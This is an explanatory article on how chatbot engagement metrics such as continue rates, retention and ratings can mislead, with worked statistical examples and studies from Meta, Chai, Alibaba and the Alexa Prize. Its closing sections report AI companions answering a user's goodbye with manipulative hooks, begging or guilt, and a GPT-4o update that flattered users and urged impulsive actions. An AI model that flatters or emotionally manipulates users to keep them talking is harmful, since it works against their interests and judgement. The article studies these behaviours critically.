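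Meta tested each version of its AI characters against a concurrent control, but Nie and colleagues also plot total growth in engagement since launch, which rises over eight versions. They warn that this growth is "not entirely attributable to model updates". For example, users can create and share characters, so a growing choice of characters could have raised engagement even if the model had stayed the same.

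### How the worse model can win

Suppose model A's continue rate is one point higher than model B's in each of two batches. Between the batches, a product change raises both rates by 3.3 points. The company is gradually replacing A with B, so A has most of the traffic in the first batch and B has most of it in the second.

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 71.0% of 9,000 episodes | 70.0% of 1,000 episodes | +1.0 points |
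| Second batch | 74.3% of 1,000 episodes | 73.3% of 9,000 episodes | +1.0 points |
| Pooled | 7,133 of 10,000 (71.3%) | 7,297 of 10,000 (73.0%) | −1.6 points |

B wins the pooled comparison because 90% of its episodes came after the product change, compared with 10% of A's. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A significance test wouldn't reveal the mistake. The standard error of the pooled difference is 0.63 points, so B's lead looks statistically significant, and collecting more episodes in the same proportions would make it look even more significant.

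The team can correct for this by stratifying by batch, which means calculating the difference between the models within each batch and then averaging the differences. Here that gives (1.0 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 1.0 point in A's favour. Giving each batch the same weight for both models is equivalent, and makes the rates 72.65% for A and 71.65% for B.

Stratifying correctly puts A ahead, but the 95% interval for its lead runs from −1.1 to +3.1 points. The interval is this wide because each batch has only 1,000 episodes from one of the models. If the same 20,000 episodes were split equally between the models in each batch, the interval would be −0.2 to +2.2 points. The uneven split needs 2.8 times as many episodes to reach that precision.

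The reversal comes from changing the traffic shares while the underlying rates are also changing. If A had 90% of the episodes in both batches, the pooled rates would correctly put it one point ahead. Bandit algorithms change the shares automatically. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes a marketing test in which an algorithm moved nearly all traffic to message A after day 8. Message B had the higher daily average on most days, but A had the higher running average, so the algorithm kept sending most traffic to A.

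An imbalance between groups of users can have the same effect within a single test. In an advertising experiment in *Beyond Basic A/B testing* (2025), people who rarely made a purchase or other "conversion" were more likely to be in the group with the new algorithm. The two groups had similar overall conversion rates, but the new algorithm did better once the analysts separated these people from the rest.

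### July against October at a sports chatbot

A chatbot that answers questions about sports launched in mainland China in June 2026, and researchers at Alibaba upgraded it between June and September. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 days of use of the old version in July with 30 days of use of the new version in October.

| Measure | October as a multiple of July |
|---|---|
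| Questions per user | 1.36 |
| Share of users with at least three sessions | 2.26 |
| Share of users active on at least three days | 2.27 |
| Day-7 retention | 2.39 |
| Share of sessions with at least three questions | 1.50 |

The sports calendar could explain part of this. The paper's examples are about basketball. The NBA's regular season starts in October, and July is in the offseason. Questions about trades and other player transactions fell from 32.1% of the total in the offseason to 3.7% in the regular season, while questions about schedules, predictions and game analysis rose from 8.0% to 20.4%. Someone asking about a trade may need only one answer, but a fan following a team has new games to ask about every week.

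The user base probably also changed. In July the product was about a month old, so it had few long-term users. The paper defines day-7 retention as the share of users who return exactly seven days after their "first observed active date". If that means the first date within the 30-day period, October's figure includes people who had already been using the chatbot for months.

For example, suppose 5% of newcomers and 25% of regular users return on day 7. If regulars are 10% of users in July and 60% in October, retention rises from 7% to 17% even if the chatbot hasn't improved. These shares are invented, but they show how much a change in the mix of users could affect retention.

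Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two periods fall in different phases of the competition, so the differences "cannot be attributed solely to the version upgrade". They don't discuss the change in the user base. They also give no confidence intervals and withhold the absolute values, so retention could have gone from 2% to 4.8% or from 20% to 48%.

The evidence that the chatbot itself improved is better. On the same 500 test questions, its score for factual correctness rose from 75.8 to 86.3, and its average response time fell from 26.4 to 15.5 seconds. The upgrade may well have helped retention, but the comparison can't show how much. Keeping a random tenth of users on the old version during October would have given a much better estimate.

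### Linking batches through an anchor

An anchor is a model that a team keeps live, unchanged, in every batch. Two models that never ran at the same time can then be compared through it:

| | Anchor | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 70.0% | A: 72.0% | +2.0 points |
| Second batch | 73.3% | B: 74.3% | +1.0 points |

In the linked estimate, A is one point ahead of B because A beat the anchor by more, even though B's raw rate is 2.3 points higher.

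To see what this assumes, write the continue rate of model i in batch k as

rate = mᵢ + uₖ + wᵢₖ.

Here mᵢ is the model's own effect, uₖ is the batch effect that all models share, and wᵢₖ is any extra effect of that batch on that model. Subtracting the anchor's rate removes uₖ but not wᵢₖ. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) calls the shared effect a "time fixed effect". *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (2022) includes both the shared and model-specific effects in its statistical model of weekday variation, and warns that almost any pattern over time is possible when the model-specific effect is large.

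A sports chatbot that is good at statistics but poor at finding news would do relatively better during the season, which is a model-specific effect. A new menu can also shrink the gap between two models' continue rates by keeping the same fraction of the people who would have left each one. The ratio of the shares who leave then stays the same, so linking weeks by that ratio works better than linking them by the difference in rates.

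An unchanged anchor can also get worse. Before the upgrade, the sports chatbot's weekly factual accuracy fell from 88% to 75% over eight weeks, as users' questions and the underlying data changed. New models would look better each month if they were compared with a declining anchor. The team could update the anchor to keep it working, but it would then no longer be the same model.

A second anchor provides a check, because the gap between two unchanged models should stay the same. Two of Chai's tests allow this check. In the first, adding a small reward model to Chai's chatbot made conversations 27.95 ± 1.29% longer than the baseline. In the later test, with the same chatbot and reward model, the gain was 36.87 ± 2.89%. The difference is 8.9 ± 3.2 points, too large to be explained by chance. So even gains relative to a concurrent baseline can change between tests, and small differences between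 Chai's separate tests may not mean much.

### Why every link adds error

A linked comparison uses four measured rates instead of two. With equal groups, this doubles the variance, so matching the precision of a side-by-side comparison takes twice as many episodes per group and four times as many in total. The extra error is small if the anchor has far more traffic than the models being tested. If it has nine times as many episodes as each new model, for example, the standard error is only about 5% higher than in a side-by-side comparison. However, more traffic can't correct for a batch that affects the models differently.

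Companies often replace the baseline each time they release a better model, which creates a chain of comparisons. Meta's eight tests after launch form such a chain. The result for version 14 had a standard error of about 1.2%. If all eight had similar errors, multiplying the gains together would give a total with a standard error of about 1.2% × √8 = 3.4%, and a 95% interval of roughly ±7%. The winner's curse also inflates the total if a company releases only the versions that did well, as in Slingshot's eight rounds.

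The Copilot paper does not multiply the results from two phases, because the controls, periods and users differed. The first phase cut the model's output length by 58.93%, and the second raised it by 20.98%. Multiplying these would give an overall cut of about 50%, but the researchers say only that the final model probably produces shorter output than the original.

### When the novelty wears off

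A new model's first week may not be typical, because users can tire of a change or come to appreciate it. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) calls these the novelty effect and the primacy effect. Either can distort a comparison between a new model's first week and an old model's fiftieth, even if both are live at the same time.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. Participants agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often they change decisions. One platform ignores the first few days of every test. At Pinterest, a "badging" feature initially raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%.

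Complete reversals seem to be rare. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. So a short test may be good enough to choose between two models, even if it gives a poor estimate of the long-term gain.

Effects on how many people use a product each day can take longer to appear. Workshop participants said changes to social media rankings take about a month to reach half their long-term effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a seven-day test would capture only about 15% of it (1 − 2^(−7/30)).

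One way to detect a novelty effect is to calculate the difference between the variants for each day and look for a steady trend. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) uses this trend to trigger an automatic warning, but notes that tests starting on a weekend can produce a similar pattern. A more direct method is to compare people who have used the new version many times with people who have just received it, on the same days. The people who get it early should be chosen at random.

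### Long-running holdout groups

A holdout group is a random set of users who don't receive new features, as *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) explains. Comparing them with everyone else measures the combined effect of many updates without chaining separate comparisons together. Suppose eight updates each raise use by 3% in a week-long test, which compounds to 27%. If users with all the updates are only 15% more active than the holdout group a year later, the short tests overstated the total, perhaps because of novelty or the winner's curse.

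Long comparisons can also show that an effect reverses over time. Facebook gave a random group of users a version of its ranking system with fewer quality rules, such as those against clickbait. Sigerson and colleagues report that these users were more active after a month, seeing about 0.4% more items, but less active after two years.

Holdouts are expensive to maintain and deprive some users of improvements, so platforms usually reserve them for their most important changes. For a chatbot, the company also has to keep the old model running. Because users outside the holdout keep receiving updates, the comparison measures the combined effect of all the updates, not the effect of any one model.

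The holdout group also needs a random share of each month's new users. Otherwise, it will gradually have a larger share of long-time, loyal users than the comparison group. To avoid survivor bias, the analysis should count users who have left.

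## Do continue rates agree with other measures of quality?

Continue rates often favour the same version of a chatbot as ratings, votes and other measures of use, but not always. Players of the role-playing game left more often after talking to the larger model, although paid raters found that it made fewer mistakes. Of three methods for choosing replies at Chai, the one that produced the longest conversations was the worst at bringing people back a month later.

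The best evidence comes from tests that randomly assign users to chatbot versions and record several measures for each version. Many other studies check whether longer existing conversations also have higher ratings, but their results can depend more on who the users were than on how good the chatbots were.

### What paid raters thought of the larger model

Shuster and colleagues asked crowdworkers to assess a small and a large variant to find out why the larger model lost more players. Both had learned from game data, and the continue rate was 73.6% for the small model and 70.6% for the large one. Neither used decoding control, because the researchers wanted to rule out having tuned it badly for the larger model.

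Each crowdworker had a conversation of the usual length with one model and flagged replies that had any of several common faults. They then gave an overall score for how much fun the conversation was and whether they would have a similar one again. The study reports "counts" of 88 for the small model and 91 for the large one. These must be conversations, because 24 of 88 is 27.3% and 31 of 91 is 34.1%, which match the reported shares of conversations without any fault.

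| Share of replies with this fault | Small model | Large model | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 3.9% | 3.0% | −0.9 (−3.1 to +1.3) |
| Wrong identity or place | 9.1% | 5.3% | −3.8 (−6.9 to −0.7) |
| Off-topic | 8.4% | 6.0% | −2.4 (−5.5 to +0.7) |
| Repetitive or boring | 2.1% | 5.3% | +3.2 (+1.0 to +5.4) |

The study does not report these intervals. They assume six independent replies per conversation, which makes them too narrow, because someone who finds one reply boring will probably find the next one boring too. If the correlation between replies in the same conversation is above about 0.1, the difference in identity and place errors is no longer significant. The difference in boring replies is no longer significant if the correlation is above about 0.2.

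The overall scores were almost equal, at 3.67 for the small model and 3.69 for the large one. This doesn't contradict the continue rates, because the sample was far too small to detect a comparable difference in scores. If individual scores had a standard deviation of one point, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.27 to +0.31. A three-percentage-point gap in continue rates is about 0.07 standard deviations of a single player's decision to continue. Detecting an equally small difference in scores would take around 3,500 conversations per model.

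### Does boredom explain why players left?

Shuster and colleagues suggest that players can overlook a mistake if the conversation is still fun, but will leave if it is dull. Crowdworkers have to finish the conversation to get paid, so boredom wouldn't affect them the same way.

The fault rates allow a rough check of whether boring replies could explain the three-point gap. For every six replies, the large model gave about 0.19 more boring ones than the small model and had about 0.43 fewer of the other faults. If those other faults had no effect on whether players continued, each boring reply would have to lower the chance of continuing by 16 points to produce the gap. If each of the other faults lowered it by 5 points, a boring reply would have to lower it by 27.

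Those are large effects for a single reply. Boredom could still be the main reason, but only if it affected players more than the crowdworkers' flags suggest. Crowdworkers may have flagged only the dullest replies, or players who came for an adventure may have been more easily bored.

Decoding control offers another check because it makes bland replies less likely. If blandness was the larger model's main problem, decoding control should have helped it more than the small model. In the two matched comparisons, it raised the larger model's continue rate by 0.0 and 1.2 points, and the small model's by 1.9 and 1.6. The average gains differ by 1.2 ± 2.8 points, so the result doesn't support the blandness explanation but is too noisy to rule it out.

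The larger model's replies were also two words shorter on average, which may have mattered in a game about acting out a scene. The larger model may also have replied more slowly, since Shuster and colleagues ran the game on servers without graphics processors.

Players had often complained about contradictions, wrong identities and off-topic replies, all of which the larger model produced less often. A team relying on complaints would therefore have chosen the larger model, but bored people may leave without complaining.

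### Longer conversations or more returning users

Measures of use can also disagree with each other. Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned new Chai users to four groups for thirty days. One group had the ordinary chatbot. In the other three, a reward model chose each reply from several candidates. The first reward model favoured replies that users were likely to answer, the second favoured replies they were unlikely to regenerate (the app has a button that requests a different reply), and the third combined the two aims.

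| Replies chosen as | Conversation length | Day-30 retention | Messages on day 30 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to be answered | +23.6% | +12.1 ± 4.4% | +39% |
| Unlikely to be regenerated | +3.6% | +24.7 ± 4.5% | +29% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3 ± 4.5% | +52% |

Choosing replies that users were likely to answer gave the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, while choosing replies they were unlikely to regenerate doubled that gain and barely lengthened conversations. Retention differed by 12.6 points between these two groups. Irvine and colleagues don't define their ± figures, but even if they are standard errors, this difference is at least twice its standard error. The combined method's 5.6-point lead over the second method could be due to chance.

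The last column is the product of the first two results, assuming that returning users had the same number of sessions in every group. On that measure, the first method beats the second again. A company that earns money from each message might therefore choose differently from one that wants as many regular users as possible.

Chai usually runs a retention test only on variants that beat the previous best on conversation length. That procedure would have missed the better methods. If the team had tried the three methods in the order of the table, neither of the last two would have qualified for one, although both kept more users.

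The disagreement may arise because a user who dislikes a reply can ask for another and carry on. The bad reply then doesn't shorten the conversation, but it may make the user less likely to return. However, the share of replies that users regenerated fell by similar amounts in all three groups (8.7%, 7.9% and 8.2%). The method designed to reduce regeneration reduced it the least, so less regeneration alone can't explain that method's higher retention.

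In all three groups, the gain in retention grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days, so a test that ended in the first week would have found smaller gains. In an earlier, shorter test that included existing users, a larger reward model trained to avoid regeneration lengthened conversations by 20.6%, compared with 3.6% in the thirty-day test.

Irvine and colleagues also compared conversation length with users' ratings. Chai asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84.3% of these ratings are four stars. Choosing replies likely to get at least three stars made conversations 9.8 ± 2.6% longer, while choosing those likely to get four stars made them only 1.2 ± 2.5% longer. So avoiding replies that users would rate badly kept people talking, but trying to pick the highest-rated ones did little.

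### Long sessions and frequent sessions

Microsoft's Zo was a chatbot for North America that used the same technology as XiaoIce. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) studied the complete logs of 2,000 Zo users. The 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than average, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average.

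Nobody assigned users to have long or short conversations, so this correlation doesn't establish that long conversations discourage people from returning. Brinkman and Grudin warn that designers can't use correlations like these to decide which length to encourage.

Part of the pattern could also come from averaging each user's session lengths. An average based on one session varies much more than an average based on ten. Suppose everyone's session lengths follow the same exponential distribution, with a mean of 18 exchanges. A user with one session has an 11% chance of averaging over 40 exchanges, while a user with ten sessions has only a 0.1% chance. The group with the longest average sessions would then consist mostly of people with few sessions, even though session length and number of sessions were unrelated.

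That wouldn't explain why the most frequent users had shorter sessions, but the definition of a session might. A gap of more than 30 minutes starts a new session, so people who take longer breaks have more sessions, and shorter ones.

The pattern also reverses when Brinkman and Grudin group users by motivation. People who treated Zo as a friend had more sessions, and longer ones, than those who came mainly for its games and other built-in skills. The first group averaged 12.2 sessions of 22.8 exchanges each, and the second averaged 3.3 sessions of 7.5 exchanges. Measuring how longer sessions affect return visits would require a test like Chai's, which assigned users at random.

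### Ratings and length in the Alexa Prize

The Alexa Prize produced many conversations with both a length and a star rating. Studies of these data seem to contradict each other. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* found no relationship between the length and rating of individual conversations in the 2017 contest. Yet *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) calls the number of turns a strong baseline for predicting ratings, one that no other simple measure had beaten. Ram and colleagues found that engagement correlated strongly with ratings, although their measure of engagement included ratings from a separate group of users.

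Averaging can explain some of the difference. Ram and colleagues calculated several of their measures for each bot as a whole, which removes most of the variation between individual users. That variation is large. In *Sounding Board* (2018), a report on the bot of that name, ratings had a standard deviation of 1.40 on a five-point scale.

Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 and the bots' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2. The choice of bot then accounts for only (0.2 ÷ 1.4)², or 2%, of the variance in individual ratings. If it also accounts for 2% of the variance in conversation length, the correlation between rating and length across individual conversations can be just 0.02, even when the bots' averages on the two measures are perfectly correlated.

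A company choosing between models needs to compare their averages, so the lack of a correlation across individual conversations is less worrying than it looks. The rankings of bots were quite stable across different kinds of rater. Ram and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the rankings by ordinary users and by the contest's judges, who were also assigned bots at random.

The length and rating of individual conversations can also be correlated because of differences between users. In *Sounding Board*, more extraverted users had slightly longer conversations (a correlation of 0.075) and gave higher ratings for conversations of the same length (0.199). An extraverted user could therefore have a long conversation and rate it highly whichever bot they talked to.

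A change may raise both ratings and conversation length without improving the conversation. According to *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), some teams in 2017 added games and quizzes to get higher ratings and longer conversations. Average length rose sharply twice, and both times the organisers told the teams to remove the games and quizzes. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* warns that judging by length may instead encourage redundant replies that annoy users.

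Tests of specific changes to a chatbot give more direct evidence. In *Alquist 2.0*, Pichl, Marek and colleagues (2020) expected that asking users more questions at the start would lead to longer conversations. For a week, they randomly assigned users to an opening with either three or eight short dialogues. The longer opening added questions about family, holidays, work, pets and other bots.

| | Three opening dialogues | Eight opening dialogues |
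|---|---|---|
| Rated conversations | 906 | 883 |
| Average rating | 3.03 | 3.01 |
| Median duration | 2 min 54 s | 2 min 55 s |
| Average turns | 13.1 | 13.1 |

The longer opening made no noticeable difference to ratings or conversation length. However, the team counted only conversations that users had rated, so the table would omit anyone the longer opening drove away before they gave a rating. A large loss is unlikely because the numbers of rated conversations were similar, but a loss of around 10% would be within the margin of error.

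Pichl and colleagues also tested three smaller changes, but reported only ratings for them. One was meant to prolong conversations by suggesting a related person or thing when the bot was running out of material. The average rating was 3.51 with these suggestions and 3.55 without them. Assuming the same standard deviation as in *Sounding Board*, the margin of error on this difference is about 0.06, so the team couldn't tell whether users minded the suggestions. The rise from 3.49 to 3.53 that they credit to paraphrasing what the user had said is also within the margin of error.

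*Athena 2.0* reports a clearer case of agreement. In one comparison, the average rating rose from 3.85 to 4.02 and conversation length rose from 35.1 to 38.1 turns, both statistically significant increases.

### What models with higher retention had in common

In *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) looked for qualities that distinguish role-playing models with high retention from those with low retention. They used A/B tests on a public role-play platform to find 53 pairs of models in which the "strong" model had higher retention than the "weak" one on at least six of seven days. They then scored samples of each model's conversations on nine factors, using simple formulas for four and GPT-4 for the other five.

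Strong models scored significantly higher than weak ones on five factors:

- length of replies
- similarity between one reply and the next
- descriptions of actions and surroundings
- expression of personal feelings and opinions
- consistency with the character's personality

The differences in variety of wording, empathy, proactivity and consistency with the character's biography were not significant. Reply length was most strongly associated with retention, which fits the suggestion that the larger model in the 2020 game lost players partly because its replies were shorter.

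The A/B tests compared models that differed in their underlying language model and training as well as in reply length. A better language model might write longer replies and keep more users for other reasons. The study therefore can't establish that making replies longer would raise retention, as the researchers acknowledge.

The result for repetition should be read with particular care, because crowdworkers in the 2020 game treated repetition as a fault. Zhang and colleagues counted two neighbouring replies as repetitive if a text-comparison model gave them a similarity above 0.95. Much of this repetition came from replies that repeated the description of the scene but changed the dialogue. Models that write long descriptions will have more of this kind of repetition, and because the researchers tested each factor separately, reply length could explain the whole effect.

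The lack of a link between retention and biographical accuracy is also weak evidence. Only 14.2% of the extracts that GPT-4 scored mentioned any facts about the character, so with 100 extracts per model, each model's accuracy was judged on about 14. But 87.5% of extracts revealed something about the character's personality, so the study had a much better chance of detecting an effect there.

Some pairs may not have differed in retention at all. If two models are equally likely to lead on each day, one of them will lead on at least six of seven days 12.5% of the time. Including such pairs would make real associations harder to find. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many pairs they tested to find these 53.

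### Votes, reward models and live use

Meta's work on its AI characters includes both agreement and a notable failure. Before the public launch, Nie and colleagues asked annotators to compare each new model's replies with the previous model's, and they preferred the new model in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. Small randomised tests of three of these versions found higher engagement breadth and depth every time, although some intervals included zero. If breadth and depth always moved together, three successes in a row would happen by chance one time in eight, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

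In another small study, the same team compared two reward models. One predicted whether users would continue after a reply, and the other predicted which reply annotators would prefer. Their scores were highly correlated, and both tended to rise from version 7 to version 12.

Version 12 failed in live use, where breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Yet on prompts from users, the preference model favoured its replies over those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. So a high correlation between two reward models is weak evidence about users, because both can make the same mistake.

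More recent evidence comes from an online shopping assistant that answers questions about images. *SkillChain* (2026) reports a one-week A/B test of a new version against the existing one, with about 80,000 daily users in the test group. The share of users who returned within the same week rose by 1.15 percentage points, and the share who returned over a full seven days rose by 1.61. In blind comparisons, annotators also preferred the new version in all five categories of request.

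An automatic language-model judge was less reliable. For practical requests, it detected almost no improvement, while annotators strongly preferred the new version. The paper doesn't break down return visits by category, so it's unclear whether users came back more often for the kinds of request where annotators saw the most improvement.

The largest comparison, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), covers 27 randomised experiments on a Meta assistant. Li, Nath and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. Before each experiment, they used it to score the candidate models' replies to 4,832 fixed prompts. They then checked whether the scores predicted each candidate's effect on engagement over seven days of live use.

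They measured success with an F1 score:

F1 = 2C ÷ (P + O)

Here P is the number of comparisons where the offline method predicted a clear gain or loss, O is the number where the live test found one, and C is the number where both found a clear effect in the same direction. An F1 of 100% means the method predicted every clear effect that the live test found, and no others.

| | Classifier score alone | Calibrated method |
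|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiments (286 comparisons) | 75.8% | 82.9% |
| Final test (113 comparisons) | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| Wrong direction in the final test | 31 | 0 |

The calibrated method uses earlier experiments to convert offline scores into predicted changes in live engagement. Li and colleagues fixed this conversion before the eight experiments in the final test, but chose how to analyse the results afterwards. The 113 comparisons also aren't independent, because several candidates in the same experiment could share a control group.

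The classifier alone did fairly well in the earlier experiments but badly in the final test, where it predicted the wrong direction in 31 of 113 comparisons. Returning within six hours may be a poor guide to a week's engagement, or the classifier may have been wrong about which replies would bring people back within six hours. The study can't separate these explanations because it doesn't compare the predictions with actual six-hour returns in the experiments.

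Even the calibrated method showed weaker agreement when the candidate and the control came from the same capability tier than when they came from different tiers. Teams choosing between small updates to one model therefore have less reason to trust an offline score, although live tests need the most users for those comparisons.

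## Why might people keep talking to a model that serves them worse?

People may keep talking to a worse model because it hasn't solved their problem yet, makes leaving awkward, or flatters them, or because they have come to depend on it. Randomised experiments have shown that bad search results and manipulative replies to a user's goodbye can increase use. The experiments on flattery mostly measured what people said they would do. The evidence on dependence is the weakest because researchers in the main trials told people when to chat, so the results couldn't show who would have come back unprompted.

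### Bad answers lead to more questions

The clearest case is a test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, described in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012). A bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again, and they clicked on more ads because these looked better next to bad results.

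Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so by the usual short-term measures the bug looked like a success. To find a better measure, the team split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show which version is better. More queries per session may mean that people are struggling, and fewer may mean that they gave up. Sessions per user is easier to interpret, because satisfied people should come back more often, so the team made it a key part of how Bing judges experiments. They would have preferred to count tasks per user but had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began.

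The same problem arises with assistants. Suppose users keep asking until they get a good answer, and assistant A gives good answers more often than assistant B:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an answer solves the task | 80% | 50% |
| Questions per task | 1.25 | 2 |
| Answers followed by another question on the same task | 20% | 50% |
| Tasks per user each month | 5 | 4 |
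| Questions per user each month | 6.25 | 8 |

People bring B fewer tasks but ask it more questions in total. A would get more questions only if B's users cut back to about three tasks a month.

Sessions per user would correctly favour A here, but it is less reliable for chatbots than this example suggests. Someone who finds out an hour later that the assistant's code doesn't run will start a new session to fix it. Li and colleagues' classifier, which predicted returns within six hours, could count many of these repairs as successes. That might be one reason it did badly in their final test, although they didn't check this.

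Kohavi and colleagues also expected unhappy users to switch to a competitor. An employee whose company provides only one assistant may have to keep using it, however bad it is.

Unfinished work is a weaker reason to keep talking when people use a model for entertainment. A player in the 2020 role-playing game had no problem to solve, so a poor reply didn't force them to start another conversation. Every episode also had the same length, so a model couldn't raise its continue rate by prolonging one. But it might still have raised the rate if its last message left the player wondering what would happen next.

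### Making it awkward to leave

Some companion apps send this kind of message when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) began by checking how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. Across three sets of real conversations, they found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2%.

The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. The share of manipulative replies was 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, gave none.

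These figures don't show that the companies intended this behavior. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character that someone wrote to be clingy may object to a goodbye even without instructions to keep users longer.

To measure the effect on users, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion answered with one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. (The neutral reply had slightly different wording in the two experiments.)

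| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| Hook: there is "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (described in text) | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| Complaining that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| Begging the user not to go | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |

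All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer than the neutral one did. The hook, which hinted at "one more thing", had the largest effect. After it, people sent about sixteen times as many further messages as after the neutral reply and stayed about six times as long. Part of that increase is automatic, because people have to send a message to find out what the "one more thing" is. Their messages were also only about five words long.

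In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but had no significant effect on how much people expected to enjoy continuing, so greater enjoyment doesn't explain why they stayed. The hook worked about equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a long conversation beforehand.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. About three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. A measure based on how often users reply would count "I'm leaving now" as continued engagement.

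The effect on real users is probably smaller, since participants said goodbye because the experiment told them to, not because they had somewhere else to be. But even a modest effect could matter in an A/B test. If 12% of conversations include a goodbye and the hook adds 3.4 messages to each of those, the average conversation gets 0.4 messages longer. That is a 2% gain if conversations average 20 user messages, or about 4% if 23% of them include a goodbye. Chai's chatbot lost about 3% of conversation length when each reply took an extra second, so a hook could hide a noticeable slowdown.

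A retention test might catch the cruder tactics. Begging and grabbing made people much more inclined to quit, so a variant that uses them could lengthen conversations but lower day-30 retention. The hook had no detectable effect on whether people intended to quit, so a retention test might miss it. However, these people read only one imaginary exchange. Someone who gets the same hook every night may learn that the "one more thing" is rarely worth staying for.

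### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT with a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users. The update is an unusually useful case because both OpenAI and journalists have described how the company decided to release it.

OpenAI says the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users too much. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

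OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version. The company says that besides complimenting users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

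OpenAI doesn't specify in its account which usage measures favoured the update, but one was the higher rate of daily return. According to the New York Times investigation in Khaleej Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the model was too eager to keep the conversation going.

Switching to sessions per user, the measure Bing's team preferred, wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because it is close to daily return. Kohavi and colleagues assumed that satisfied users come back more often, which is a reasonable assumption for detecting bad search results. But users may also feel satisfied, and come back, because a chatbot flatters them.

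The episode doesn't show that most users were unhappy with the update. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, while users in the A/B test had liked it. The model was also live too briefly to show whether the higher return rate would have lasted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic, so the version OpenAI restored had problems too.

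Controlled experiments give better evidence that people can prefer flattery that affects their judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that was randomly assigned either to affirm what they had done or not to.

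People who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They still rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

It is harder to say that the affirming chatbot served these people worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked people to recall ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. The two other experiments avoid this problem by using invented situations based on Reddit posts whose writers other users had voted to be at fault. Those two experiments also found larger effects on judgement. But all three experiments measured only whether people said they would return, not whether they did.

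Average use can also hide serious harm to a small number of people. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

If a model drove away every user in that group, and those users had as many conversations as other people, the continue rate would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points. At a base rate of 72%, detecting a change that small would take about 6.5 million episodes per variant. The rate might even rise, since some of the people in crisis were using ChatGPT for many hours a day.

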